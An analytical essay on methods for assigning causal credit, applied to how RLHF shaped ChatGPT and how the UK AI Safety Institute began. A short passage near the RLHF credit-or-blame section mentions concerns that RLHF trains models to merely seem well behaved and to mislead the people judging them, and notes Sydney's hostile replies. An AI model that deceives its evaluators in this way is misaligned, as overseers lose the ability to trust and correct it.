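Process tracing means using documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps between a possible cause and an outcome. Political scientists distinguish *hoop tests* from *smoking gun tests*. In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence they would expect to find if the claim were true, so its absence counts heavily against the claim. For example, if a published method shaped a company's tests, someone at the company should have seen it before the company designed them. In a smoking gun test, researchers look for evidence that would strongly support the claim, but that they wouldn't expect to find even if the claim were true. If the claim is that a government request led to the tests, such evidence could be a memo in which the chief executive plans to cancel them unless the government asks for them.

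Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) show in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* that confirming many steps between a cause and an outcome can fall far short of proving that the outcome depended on the cause. Suppose trials find that a medicine raises the proportion of healthy children from one third to two thirds. Ann took it and is healthy. If the medicine helps one child in three and does nothing for the rest, half of the healthy children who took it would have been healthy anyway, so the chance that it helped Ann is 1/2. But the same trials are also consistent with a medicine that helps two children in three and harms the third, in which case it certainly helped her. The probability that Ann owes her health to the medicine therefore lies between 1/2 and 1.

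Now suppose we observe a long chain of equally strong steps between the medicine and her health, and each turned out as expected. Even with unlimited steps, the range might narrow only to between 0.58 and 1.

The best possible chain has a single intermediate step. Suppose Ann could get the medicine only by prescription, and it cures any child who would otherwise be sick. If we learn that she took it, the probability that the prescription caused her recovery is exactly 2/3, because one child in three would have been healthy without it. No evidence about intermediate steps can guarantee a higher minimum. If she never took the medicine, the probability is 0. Evidence about the steps can therefore rule out a cause (a hoop test) but can't confirm one (a smoking gun test).

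Dawid and colleagues note that information about the individual's characteristics can narrow the range much more. For a historian, the equivalent is evidence about what the company would have done anyway. The chief executive's memo is valuable because it describes that alternative, whereas a tenth email showing that staff discussed the method adds little.

The longer the chain, the less likely it also is that the outcome depended on the first event. If influence runs only along the chain and the links are independent, the probability of that dependence is the product of the probabilities for the links. Suppose a paper persuaded a researcher, who persuaded a manager, who persuaded the board, which ordered the tests. If each event had an 80% chance of being necessary for the next, the chance that the tests depended on the paper is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

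Process tracing is much better at showing which process produced the outcome. In the second history of the testing example, the office's files would show that it dropped its draft rule before testing began, even if they couldn't show how the companies would have scored without the researchers.

The obvious way to fill in the missing rows is to interview the people involved, but they may overrate their own part, through ordinary optimism or because their next grant depends on it. For example, an advocate of ideas who thinks that the method alone would have scored 60, and the other channels nothing, can claim 65 points without contradicting any known facts. It helps to ask people about each other's contributions as well as their own, and to ask the officials and executives who made the decisions what they would otherwise have done.

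### Comparing countries and companies

If one country had the method and the researchers but no office, its score can be used as an estimate for the I + P row. This assumes the two countries are alike in everything else that affects the score, which is easier to defend for two similar companies than for two governments.

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s, is a systematic way to make such comparisons. The researcher records which conditions were present in each case and whether the outcome occurred, then looks for the simplest combinations that account for the successes. These combinations are much like Mackie's minimal sufficient sets. The example below uses five invented countries.

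| Country | Idea | Researchers | Office | Do companies adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A and B differ only in whether the office was present, and companies adopted the measure in both, so the idea and the researchers were enough for adoption. Comparing A with C shows that the idea and the office were also enough. The analysis therefore recovers the sets I + P and I + N.

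This depends heavily on country E. Without it, every remaining country has the idea, and the simplest rule that fits is "researchers or office", which leaves the idea out. Real comparisons of AI policy are likely to have this problem, because a method published online reaches every country at once. We can learn something from them about people and institutions but very little about ideas. Countries also copy one another, so five governments that opened offices after seeing the first one are not five separate tests.

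Another danger is choosing cases because they succeeded. Imagine 40 companies that all have the method. Researchers campaign at 20 of them, and 12 adopt the measure. Of the 20 without a campaign, 9 adopt it. A historian who studies only the 12 successes might credit the researchers with all of them. But judging by the companies without a campaign, 9 of the 20 that researchers approached would probably have adopted the measure anyway. If campaigning never put a company off, only about 3 of the 12 successes depended on it. The historian has to look at the failed campaigns and the companies nobody approached to find this out.

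### Dividing an outcome between two risk factors

With enough comparable cases, we can estimate shares of credit from outcome rates. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (June 2026) set out a method for two causes that are each either present or absent. They contrast it with cruder rules such as "last-click attribution", which credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even if an earlier one made the customer more likely to respond. Giving all the credit for a safety measure to the office that signed the final document would be a similar mistake.

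Their main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both, almost the same as the figures VanderWeele and Knol cite.

A person's *causal type* is what would happen to them under each of the four combinations. We can't observe anyone's type, because each person lives through only one combination. Luo and his co-authors narrow the possibilities with two assumptions. The first is *no confounding*, which means that exposure is unrelated to type, at least among people who are alike in other measured ways. The second is *monotonicity*, which means that neither exposure ever prevents cancer. This worker, who has cancer, could then be any of five types. A third assumption, the "active-only rule", determines how to divide responsibility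 for each type.

| When this type gets cancer | Probability for this worker | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Whenever they smoke | 6.2–18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Whenever exposed to asbestos | 0–12.2% | 0% | 100% |
| With either exposure | 0–12.2% | 50% | 50% |
| In any case | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

A factor's *average causal responsibility* is its share for each type, weighted by the probability of that type. Writing R₀₀ for the risk with neither exposure, R₁₀ for smoking alone, R₀₁ for asbestos alone and R₁₁ for both, smoking's responsibility is

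*(R₁₁ + R₁₀ − R₀₁ − R₀₀) ÷ 2R₁₁ = 51.77%*

Asbestos gets 45.57%, and the other 2.66% goes to background factors.

These figures are exact, even though most of the probabilities are known only as ranges. As in Pearce and Greenland's group of two, we cannot tell from the data whether each person is vulnerable to a different exposure, or one needs both exposures and the other needs either one. But under the active-only rule, smoking and asbestos each get one full share in both cases. The formula is also the Shapley value of the average risks, divided by the risk with both exposures. This follows from additivity, because each type's shares are its Shapley values.

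Other rules give different results. Luo and colleagues try one that treats negligent exposure at work as more blameworthy, one that assigns more to smoking, and a "balanced" rule that assigns more to the person's own vulnerability.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active-only | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Balanced | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Smoking-oriented | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
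| Workplace-oriented | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The unknown probabilities leave a gap of only about one percentage point, while the choice of rule changes smoking's share by almost 30 points. But the data can sometimes matter more than the choice of rule. When Luo and his co-authors raise the risk from asbestos alone to a hypothetical 4%, asbestos gets the largest share under all four rules.

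For the testing example, suppose the scores are the percentages of companies that adopt the measure, and every company has the method. The adoption rate is 10% with neither the researchers nor the office, 70% with only the researchers, 60% with only the office and 100% with both. The active-only rule gives the researchers 50%, the office 40% and the background 10%.

Real AI safety outcomes fit these assumptions poorly. A government may open an office because researchers are already influential, which breaks the assumption that neither factor affects the other. An office could also do harm if companies treat its minimum standard as all they need to meet. There are only a few leading AI companies from which to estimate rates, and Luo and his co-authors have not yet extended the method to three causes. The closely related *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary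 Exposures* (2026) uses a second outcome to estimate the probabilities of different interactions, which could help where data on a second outcome exist.

### When a leading scientist dies

A natural experiment removes a cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which avoids much of the confounding. Some of the best evidence about the people channel comes from studies of scientists who died while still active.

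*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. Using 5,267 pairs of a star and a co-author, it compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators were still alive. After a star's death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The loss was larger for co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's, but no larger for those whose star had been well connected to the main funding agency. This suggests they lost a source of ideas more than a source of influence.

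A later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined what happened to the whole field after the deaths of 452 stars, some sudden and some expected. For each paper that a star had published as senior author in the last five years of life, an algorithm built a subfield by finding other papers on the same subject. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living stars, matched on journal, year, number of authors, early citations and the star's age.

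| Papers in the subfield, excluding the star's own | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By the star's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| All | +5.2% (imprecise) |

The total did not fall, because collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the papers. Most of the growth came from outsiders to the subfield, whose work was unusually likely to be influential. The number of non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed. Outsiders seem to have held back because they were reluctant to challenge the stars, rather than because the stars kept them out by controlling money or journals.

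An evaluator who interviewed only a star's collaborators would therefore hear about a real loss but could miss a larger gain elsewhere. The collaborators were complements to the star, while many outsiders were substitutes who had held back. These figures include the work of whoever took the star's place, so the estimate of one person's but-for impact also depends on whether the baseline counts replacements.

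In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) use 63 unexpected deaths and 9,263 pairs to show that the loss also depends on how similar the collaborators' expertise was. High-quality output fell significantly only for co-authors with expertise close to the star's. The number of papers fell more for the closest and most distant co-authors than for those in between. Si and Wang attribute this to close colleagues losing someone to learn from and distant ones losing skills they cannot easily replace.

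These studies fill in only part of the table. A scientist who dies leaves behind papers, methods and trained students, so the estimates measure what the person would have added by staying, not what the field would have been like without them from the start. The studies also count papers and grants, not changes in what companies do. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to sciences with very small teams or very expensive projects, and AI safety has some of both. Departures from AI companies may be a closer comparison, but people often leave over a dispute about safety or strategy that may itself affect what the company does next.

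### Asking experts for the missing scores

Some rows will have no comparable case and no natural experiment, so a historian will have to ask experts for estimates. Asking for scores is better than asking for shares, because the answer to a question such as "How much testing would there have been if nobody had championed the method?" doesn't depend on a rule for dividing credit. In a structured exercise, each expert privately gives a low, high and best estimate for each row, then sees the others' reasons and can revise. The organiser can check that the answers are consistent. For example, if everyone agrees that no channel does harm, a channel shouldn't score higher alone than when paired with another.

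Even rough answers can help. Suppose we know the but-for impacts, and experts estimate that the idea alone would have achieved 5 to 20 points, the researchers alone 10 to 25 and the office alone 0 to 5. The formulas then give ideas 42 to 50 points, people 29 to 38 and institutions 18 to 24. These ranges no longer overlap, so if the experts are right, ideas get the most credit and institutions the least.

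Errors that affect all three solo scores equally don't change the shares. An expert who overestimates how readily companies adopt new measures might put every solo score 10 points too high. In the formula for ideas, this adds 10/3 and subtracts 20/6, which cancel, and the same happens for people and institutions. Overrating one channel and underrating the others does change the shares, and experts who work on that channel are the most likely to make this mistake.

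Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they have read the same histories or talked to the same people. If *k* experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, they are equivalent to only *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent experts. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more of the same kind can't raise that number above 2. It would be better to find one or two who saw the events from a different organisation.

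## Two cases: learning from human feedback and the UK's AI safety institute

For real cases, an analyst has to build the outcome table from whatever evidence exists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good case to try this on, because people who were involved in it have argued publicly about what would have happened without it.

### How RLHF reached ChatGPT

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful. In RLHF, people then rank several of its answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People rank only a small sample of answers, and the reward model estimates how they would rank the rest.

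Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei set out this version of the technique in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. They used it to teach programs to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. About 5,000 comparisons took only five hours of human labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The general idea was older, and the paper cites several earlier methods of learning from people's preferences, as well as TAMER, a framework for training a program by rewarding it by hand.

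*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) gives a first-hand history. Before 2017, Christiano recalls, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered using simulated feedback first, but Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that starting with real human feedback would be more persuasive. Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017. In 2018 he started a larger team to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Leike replaced him.

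Two papers connect this work to ChatGPT, according to the explainer *How was ChatGPT Trained?* The first, from September 2020, used human feedback to improve summaries. The second, from March 2022, introduced InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. Ryan Lowe led the effort to get the method into products.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) says it started with a model in the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. OpenAI then collected rankings, built a reward model and applied reinforcement learning. The order matters for the dispute below because the first step, imitation, is the main candidate for a substitute. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports estimates that the chatbot had 100 million users by January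 2023.

By 2023, RLHF was the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*. *A genealogy of AI safety* still treats it as standard in 2026, though companies now combine it with other kinds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics and programming mostly from rewards based on software checks, such as whether an answer was correct. Its last stage of training also used reward models based on human preferences.

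### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano published his retrospective in January 2023 to answer people who thought RLHF research had done harm by making AI more profitable. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, and that as it became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of it.

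Habryka's evidence that RLHF's effect was not overdetermined is the time between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Laboratories had strong reasons to improve on GPT-3, yet he said that no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The difference in quality between GPT-3 and ChatGPT could show that RLHF had a large effect, but not whether something else would have had the same effect without it. Habryka put the time between the releases at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

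Most of the other claims are about a backup (someone else who would have used RLHF), a substitute (a different method that would have done the same job) or timing.

| Claim | Made by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good | Christiano | Backup |
| No independent laboratory had built an RLHF system | Habryka | Backup (denies one existed) |
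| Supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect | Christiano | Substitute |
| Supervised training would have made it much harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things | Habryka | Substitute (denies it was adequate) |
| Somebody was definitely going to do RLHF sooner or later | Christiano | Timing |
| People would have discovered how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 | Christiano | Timing |

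Another commenter attributed most of the excitement to ChatGPT being free and easy to use, and Christiano partly agreed. The commenter's claim is about an additional cause, and it could be true whether or not RLHF had a backup or a substitute.

The history supports Christiano on whether particular people were replaceable *after* 2017. Leadership of the work passed from one person to another, and OpenAI's list of contributors to ChatGPT begins with Schulman and includes Leike and Lowe, but not Christiano, Irving or Amodei.

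Schulman's case is weaker evidence that RLHF would have appeared without the safety researchers. Habryka objects that Schulman was motivated by safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubts that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thinks Schulman wants to make useful things. But Schulman was already working with safety researchers in 2016, when he wrote a paper with Christiano, Amodei and Chris Olah.

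Habryka's list of laboratories omits DeepMind, whose researchers published their own programme for this kind of work, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In September 2022 the company also described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But DeepMind was not an independent backup either, because it had helped to write the 2017 paper and had since hired Irving. Several organisations could have continued the work, but they had learned it from the same small group. The older research on learning from preferences is a better candidate for an independent backup, because the people who did it had the general idea without any connection to OpenAI.

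**Substitutes.** Comparing two of OpenAI's models comes close to an experiment. According to comments under the post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated most highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One user who had tried conversing with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better, while another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so even a large difference would not have been conclusive.

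The comparison also depends on what counts as the idea. The older model learned from human ratings too, and the commenters disagreed about whether to call its training a type of reinforcement learning. If the idea is to train a model on people's judgements of its answers, both models used it, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without it. If the idea is the reward model and the reinforcement learning, the comparison suggests that the idea added fairly little.

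In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. But another commenter pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been trained with RLHF. Microsoft seems to have done the supervised training badly, so Sydney is a poor guide to how well supervised training could have worked in place of RLHF.

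Christiano conceded that supervised fine-tuning "is worse". One of the more useful suggestions in the thread is that RLHF may do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones. Tests of average quality would not show this, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers.

Christiano thought it was valuable to do RLHF before it became commercially important, so that researchers could move on to harder problems. If he is right, the early work had a large but-for impact on what safety researchers could study in 2019, but a small one on what products companies would sell in 2025.

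Habryka complained that defenders of RLHF had previously told him the opposite, that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, though he added that he might be misremembering Christiano's own position. Someone could hold the two views at different times, but an evaluator should be suspicious of anyone who claims credit for the benefits of their work as irreplaceable, then answers for its harms by saying others would have done it anyway.

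### An argument about adding up

Christiano also objected to the size of Habryka's figure. He thought that if ChatGPT could account for $10 billion, so could OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions and many other things, and the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. A commenter replied that but-for impacts can add up to more than the total. For example, if neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, their separate impacts sum to twice the company's.

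Christiano noticed another error in his own argument, which was that it added up effect sizes when only variances add up. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Its variance is 100² = 10,000, in units of billions of dollars squared. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10² = 100, so there is room for a hundred independent causes of that size, not ten.

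Much of the original argument between Habryka and Christiano was about what they were measuring. The dispute became much smaller when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, a figure Christiano said he could probably agree with. They still disagreed about how long withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16.

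### An outcome table for RLHF

To build a table, let the outcome be the quality of the best chatbot available to the public at the end of 2022. ChatGPT scores 100, and whatever the public would have had without any of the three channels scores 0. The idea (I) is RLHF in the narrow sense of a reward model plus reinforcement learning. The people (P) are Christiano, Irving, Leike, Amodei and the others who developed it largely out of concern about safety. The institution (N) is OpenAI, including its base models, computing power and willingness to release a product. Everyone else does what they would have done in each situation.

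| Channels present | Score | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | By definition |
| I | 0–10 | Other companies could read the 2017 paper but kept their best chatbots private |
| P | 0–10 | The researchers would have had neither the method nor OpenAI's models |
| N | 20–80 | OpenAI's other staff could have trained a chatbot on written dialogues |
| I + P | 10–30 | DeepMind and Anthropic employed some of the researchers but released no comparable chatbot in 2022 |
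| I + N | 60–100 | Schulman's team could have used the published method |
| P + N | 30–95 | Christiano thinks supervised training would have worked about as well, and Habryka does not |
| I + P + N | 100 | By definition |

These ranges are judgements, and others might choose different ones. If we assume that no channel ever does harm, applying the rules to every combination of scores within the ranges gives the following limits.

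| Measure | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for impact | 5–70 | 0–40 | 70–90 |
| Shapley value | 2–45 | 0–34 | 42–89 |

The Shapley ranges for ideas and institutions overlap slightly, but OpenAI always has the largest share. With three channels, the difference between two channels' Shapley shares is the average of the difference in their scores when each is alone and the difference when each is paired with the third. OpenAI scores at least 10 points more than the idea when each is alone, and at least as much as the idea when each is paired with the researchers. OpenAI's share is therefore at least 5 points larger than the idea's. By the same method, it is at least 20 points larger than the researchers'.

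This result is less impressive for OpenAI as an organisation than it looks, because the institution channel includes GPT-3.5 and the free chat interface, which both depended on other people and ideas. A historian of language models would want to credit those people and ideas separately, and OpenAI's share would then probably fall.

Whether ideas or people get more credit depends mainly on how well supervised training would have substituted for the method. This affects both rows in which OpenAI is present without the method. Suppose the idea and the researchers would have scored 5 each alone and 20 together, and the idea and OpenAI would have scored 80 together.

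| How good is the substitute? | N | P + N | Shapley share of ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as RLHF | 75 | 90 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 78.3 |
| Much worse | 30 | 40 | 32.5 | 12.5 | 55.0 |

The idea's share roughly quadruples while the researchers' hardly changes, so the idea's share becomes the larger of the two. If a chatbot has to score 60 to become a mass product, the idea's INUS status also depends on the substitute. OpenAI reaches 60 by itself with a good substitute, so RLHF belongs to no minimal sufficient set. With a poor one, the only minimal sufficient set is I + N, so RLHF is necessary. If the required score is 100, ChatGPT's own quality, all three channels are necessary in both versions.

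The researchers' low share also depends on when we remove them. In the row for I + N, they have already published the 2017 paper. If we remove them before publication, and nobody else would have developed the method in time, we use the row for OpenAI alone. Their but-for impact then rises from 0–40 to 20–80.

A later deadline would have the opposite effect. By the end of 2024, several companies had good chatbots, and many of the missing combinations might have produced one too. But those companies were responding partly to ChatGPT, so their products don't clearly show what they would have done without it.

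### Credit or blame?

So far, a better chatbot has counted as a success, but a more useful AI system isn't necessarily a safer one. OpenAI credits RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. On the other hand, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* predicted that people interested only in capabilities would want the method too, because it allowed a model with 1.3 billion parameters to match one with 175 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and more of them make it more expensive to run.)

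Critics also worry that RLHF teaches models to seem well behaved and so hides problems that researchers would otherwise fix. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of the failures they most need to study, such as a model misleading the people who judge it. Habryka was most concerned that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and brought less careful companies into the field.

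None of this changes the scores in the table. If the outcome was harmful on balance, the same Shapley shares divide blame instead of credit. Both shrink if the researchers were replaceable. If somebody else would have built ChatGPT in the same month, the safety researchers deserve neither blame for the race nor credit for the reduction in harmful outputs. Christiano's position avoids this symmetry because it relies on timing. He thinks the early years helped safety researchers a good deal and barely affected commerce, and he guesses that his own work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. His position is coherent, but it holds only if commerce had little use for RLHF until shortly before 2022.

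### How the UK institute began

The order of events around the UK's AI Safety Institute is well documented, but it is harder to know what else might have happened, because governments announce what they have decided much more readily than what they would otherwise have done.

The institute combined the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe with the idea that governments should be able to examine AI systems themselves instead of relying on what companies tell them. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued for that kind of capacity in 2021.

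ChatGPT and then GPT-4, released in March 2023, made both ideas seem more urgent. That month an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. A few days later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

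By then the government had an organisation to build on. In April it had promised an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce inside its new science and technology department. The government modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic by working outside the usual procedures. The AI taskforce's purpose was broad at first, and included building up Britain's own capabilities and encouraging businesses and public services to adopt AI.

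Its focus narrowed over the summer. In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety and that the three companies would give the government early or priority access to their models. He also appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had warned in a *Financial Times* essay in April against a race to build what he called "God-like AI". Hogarth said that when he arrived, the department had only one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. He recruited more from universities and companies, and his advisory board included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

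Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat and official, led the preparations for the summit. Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October and launched it at the Bletchley Park summit a week later. The institute was the taskforce under a new name, with a permanent role and the same chair.

### Which causes could others have replaced?

No one person seems to have been necessary for these ideas to reach ministers. Many people had warned of catastrophe, and more than one had argued for government testing. In June 2023, for instance, Tony Blair and William Hague called for a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. If Whittlestone and Clark had never written their paper, ministers would probably have received a similar proposal anyway. The ideas themselves may still have been necessary, because a taskforce without them might well have spent its money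 on computing power and on helping companies use AI.

The open letters look replaceable for the same reason, since each was part of a larger wave of concern. That wave is harder to imagine without ChatGPT or something like it. Christiano himself writes of a "ChatGPT-style wakeup", which connects the two cases. If RLHF made ChatGPT arrive sooner, it may also deserve some credit for the UK institute, even from people who regret its effect on the race between companies.

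Sunak's contribution is the hardest to judge. As prime minister he could set priorities for the whole government, and he chose to stake some of his reputation on AI safety. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute, but this is only weak evidence that a different prime minister would have founded it, because keeping an organisation that already has staff and agreements with companies is much easier than creating one.

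Other countries' institutes don't settle how much depended on Sunak either. The United States announced its own during the Bletchley summit, and Japan followed in early 2024. The American decision suggests that a government could reach the same idea without Sunak, but British and American officials had been talking for months, and the summit gave both governments a deadline.

Hogarth may have affected the institute's quality more than its existence. Someone else could have chaired it, but a conventional appointment might not have attracted the same researchers. A yes/no measure of whether the institute exists leaves out that part of his contribution. It also leaves out Irving's work as research director, because he joined in 2024, after the institute was founded.

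The taskforce saved time because it had money, a chair and a growing team five months before the summit. Without it, Sunak could have announced an institute at Bletchley and spent the next year hiring for it, much as other governments did.

### An outcome table for the institute

The score here is the percentage chance that, by the end of 2023, Britain would have had a government body with its own technical staff to test leading companies' models for dangerous capabilities. Every scenario includes ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public alarm about them. Removing the people means replacing Sunak with a less interested prime minister and Hogarth with a conventional official. Removing the institution means removing the taskforce and its budget. Removing the ideas means the government worries about AI's effects on jobs, bias and disinformation, but not about catastrophe.

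| Channels present | Chance (%) | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Treated as zero for simplicity |
| I, P or N alone | 0–5 each | There was too little time to supply the other two |
| I + P | 20–60 | Sunak could have started from scratch, as he did with the taskforce, but hiring takes time |
| I + N | 20–70 | Another prime minister might have accepted the same advice, or left the taskforce to promote AI |
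| P + N | 0–15 | Without the fear of catastrophe, the taskforce had other work to do |
| I + P + N | 100 | It happened |

The ranges are as rough as those for RLHF, and they produce the following results.

| Measure | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for impact | 85–100 | 30–80 | 40–80 |
| Shapley value | 33–57 | 13–41 | 16–43 |

The but-for impacts sum to at least 155, so the three channels were strong complements throughout these ranges. Unlike in the RLHF case, ideas always get at least as much Shapley credit as either of the other channels. That credit belongs to the ideas channel as a whole, which was not replaceable even though each idea's author was.

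That result is fairly fragile. It depends on P + N staying low, and at the edge of the ranges ideas only tie with people or institutions. The institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" reflects a greater emphasis on national security and crime. Someone could argue that worries about cyberattacks would also have been enough to justify testing in 2023, without any talk of catastrophe. If that raised P + N to 50%, ideas could fall behind both people and institutions.

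Whether people or institutions rank higher for credit depends mostly on what a different prime minister would have done. Suppose ideas, people and institutions each had no chance alone, ideas and people together had a 40% chance, and people and institutions together had a 10% chance.

| Chance for I + N | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| 70% | 48.3 | 18.3 | 33.3 |

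A set of channels that gives only a chance of the outcome is not sufficient for it, so to assign INUS status we have to say what would have happened. If no pair of channels would have been enough, all three were necessary parts of the only sufficient set. If another prime minister would have founded the institute in time, I + N was enough, and the people were not necessary. Sunak and Hogarth would still be causes of the institute that Britain got, because they made the decisions and did the hiring, while their imagined replacements never acted.

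A later deadline would again reduce the but-for impact of the people involved. If the question is whether Britain would have had such a body by the end of 2025, a second government would have had time to act, and Britain would have had time to copy another country. Sunak's clearer achievement was getting Britain to act early, which helped it influence how other countries designed their institutes.

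People disagree less about the value of the institute than about the value of RLHF, but whether it did more good than harm can still be disputed. The institute began without the powers of a regulator, and companies gave it access voluntarily. It may have made them test more carefully and taught the government enough to write better laws. It could also have reassured the public without being able to stop a dangerous release, or made legislation seem less urgent. An evaluator who wants to credit anyone with safer AI, and not just with a new institute, also needs an estimate of what the testing changed, which none of the rows above contains.

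## Crediting past work and choosing what to fund next

People usually ask how much an organisation contributed because they have a decision to make, such as who should win a prize or which of two groups should get a grant. A fair measure of credit for past work can be a poor guide to what to fund next.

### When several organisations claim the same success

By 2018, Charity Science, which helped people start new charities, had supported the two founders of Fortify Health. The project would not have existed without the founders, and both thought the same was true of Charity Science. Early donors funded the project on Charity Science's recommendation. The founders, Charity Science and the donors could therefore each claim 100% of the credit for what Fortify Health achieved.

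All three claims can be true because each compares what happened with a different imagined world, so but-for impacts need not sum to 100%. But a claim of 100% is often too high. Without Charity Science, the founders might have found another backer or done something else just as useful.

Overlapping claims are different from a miscount. In the 1990s, separate groups at the World Health Organization estimated the deaths from different diseases. In one low-income country, their figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles added up to more than the total deaths from all causes. Each death was supposed to be counted under only one disease, so some of those figures had to be wrong.

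Even true but-for claims can mislead funders who treat them as returns on money. Suppose four organisations each spend $500 encouraging a woman to give to charity, and she gives $1,000 that she would not have given if any one of the four had been missing. Each organisation can truthfully report that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Whether a donor should fund something depends on which costs will be paid anyway. Suppose GiveWell spends $6 researching charities and The Life You Can Save spends $6 publicising the research. Together they raise $10, and neither would raise anything alone. If GiveWell will do the research anyway, a donor can raise $10 by spending $6 on the publicity. If the donor has to pay for both, they spend $12 to raise the same $10.

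GiveWell might also do the research only if it expects somebody to publicise it. In that case, paying for the publicity causes another $6 of spending on research. Whether that matters depends on what GiveWell's own funders would otherwise have done with their $6. If they would have given it to an equally good charity, paying for the publicity was a poor use of money.

### How organisations count their own impact

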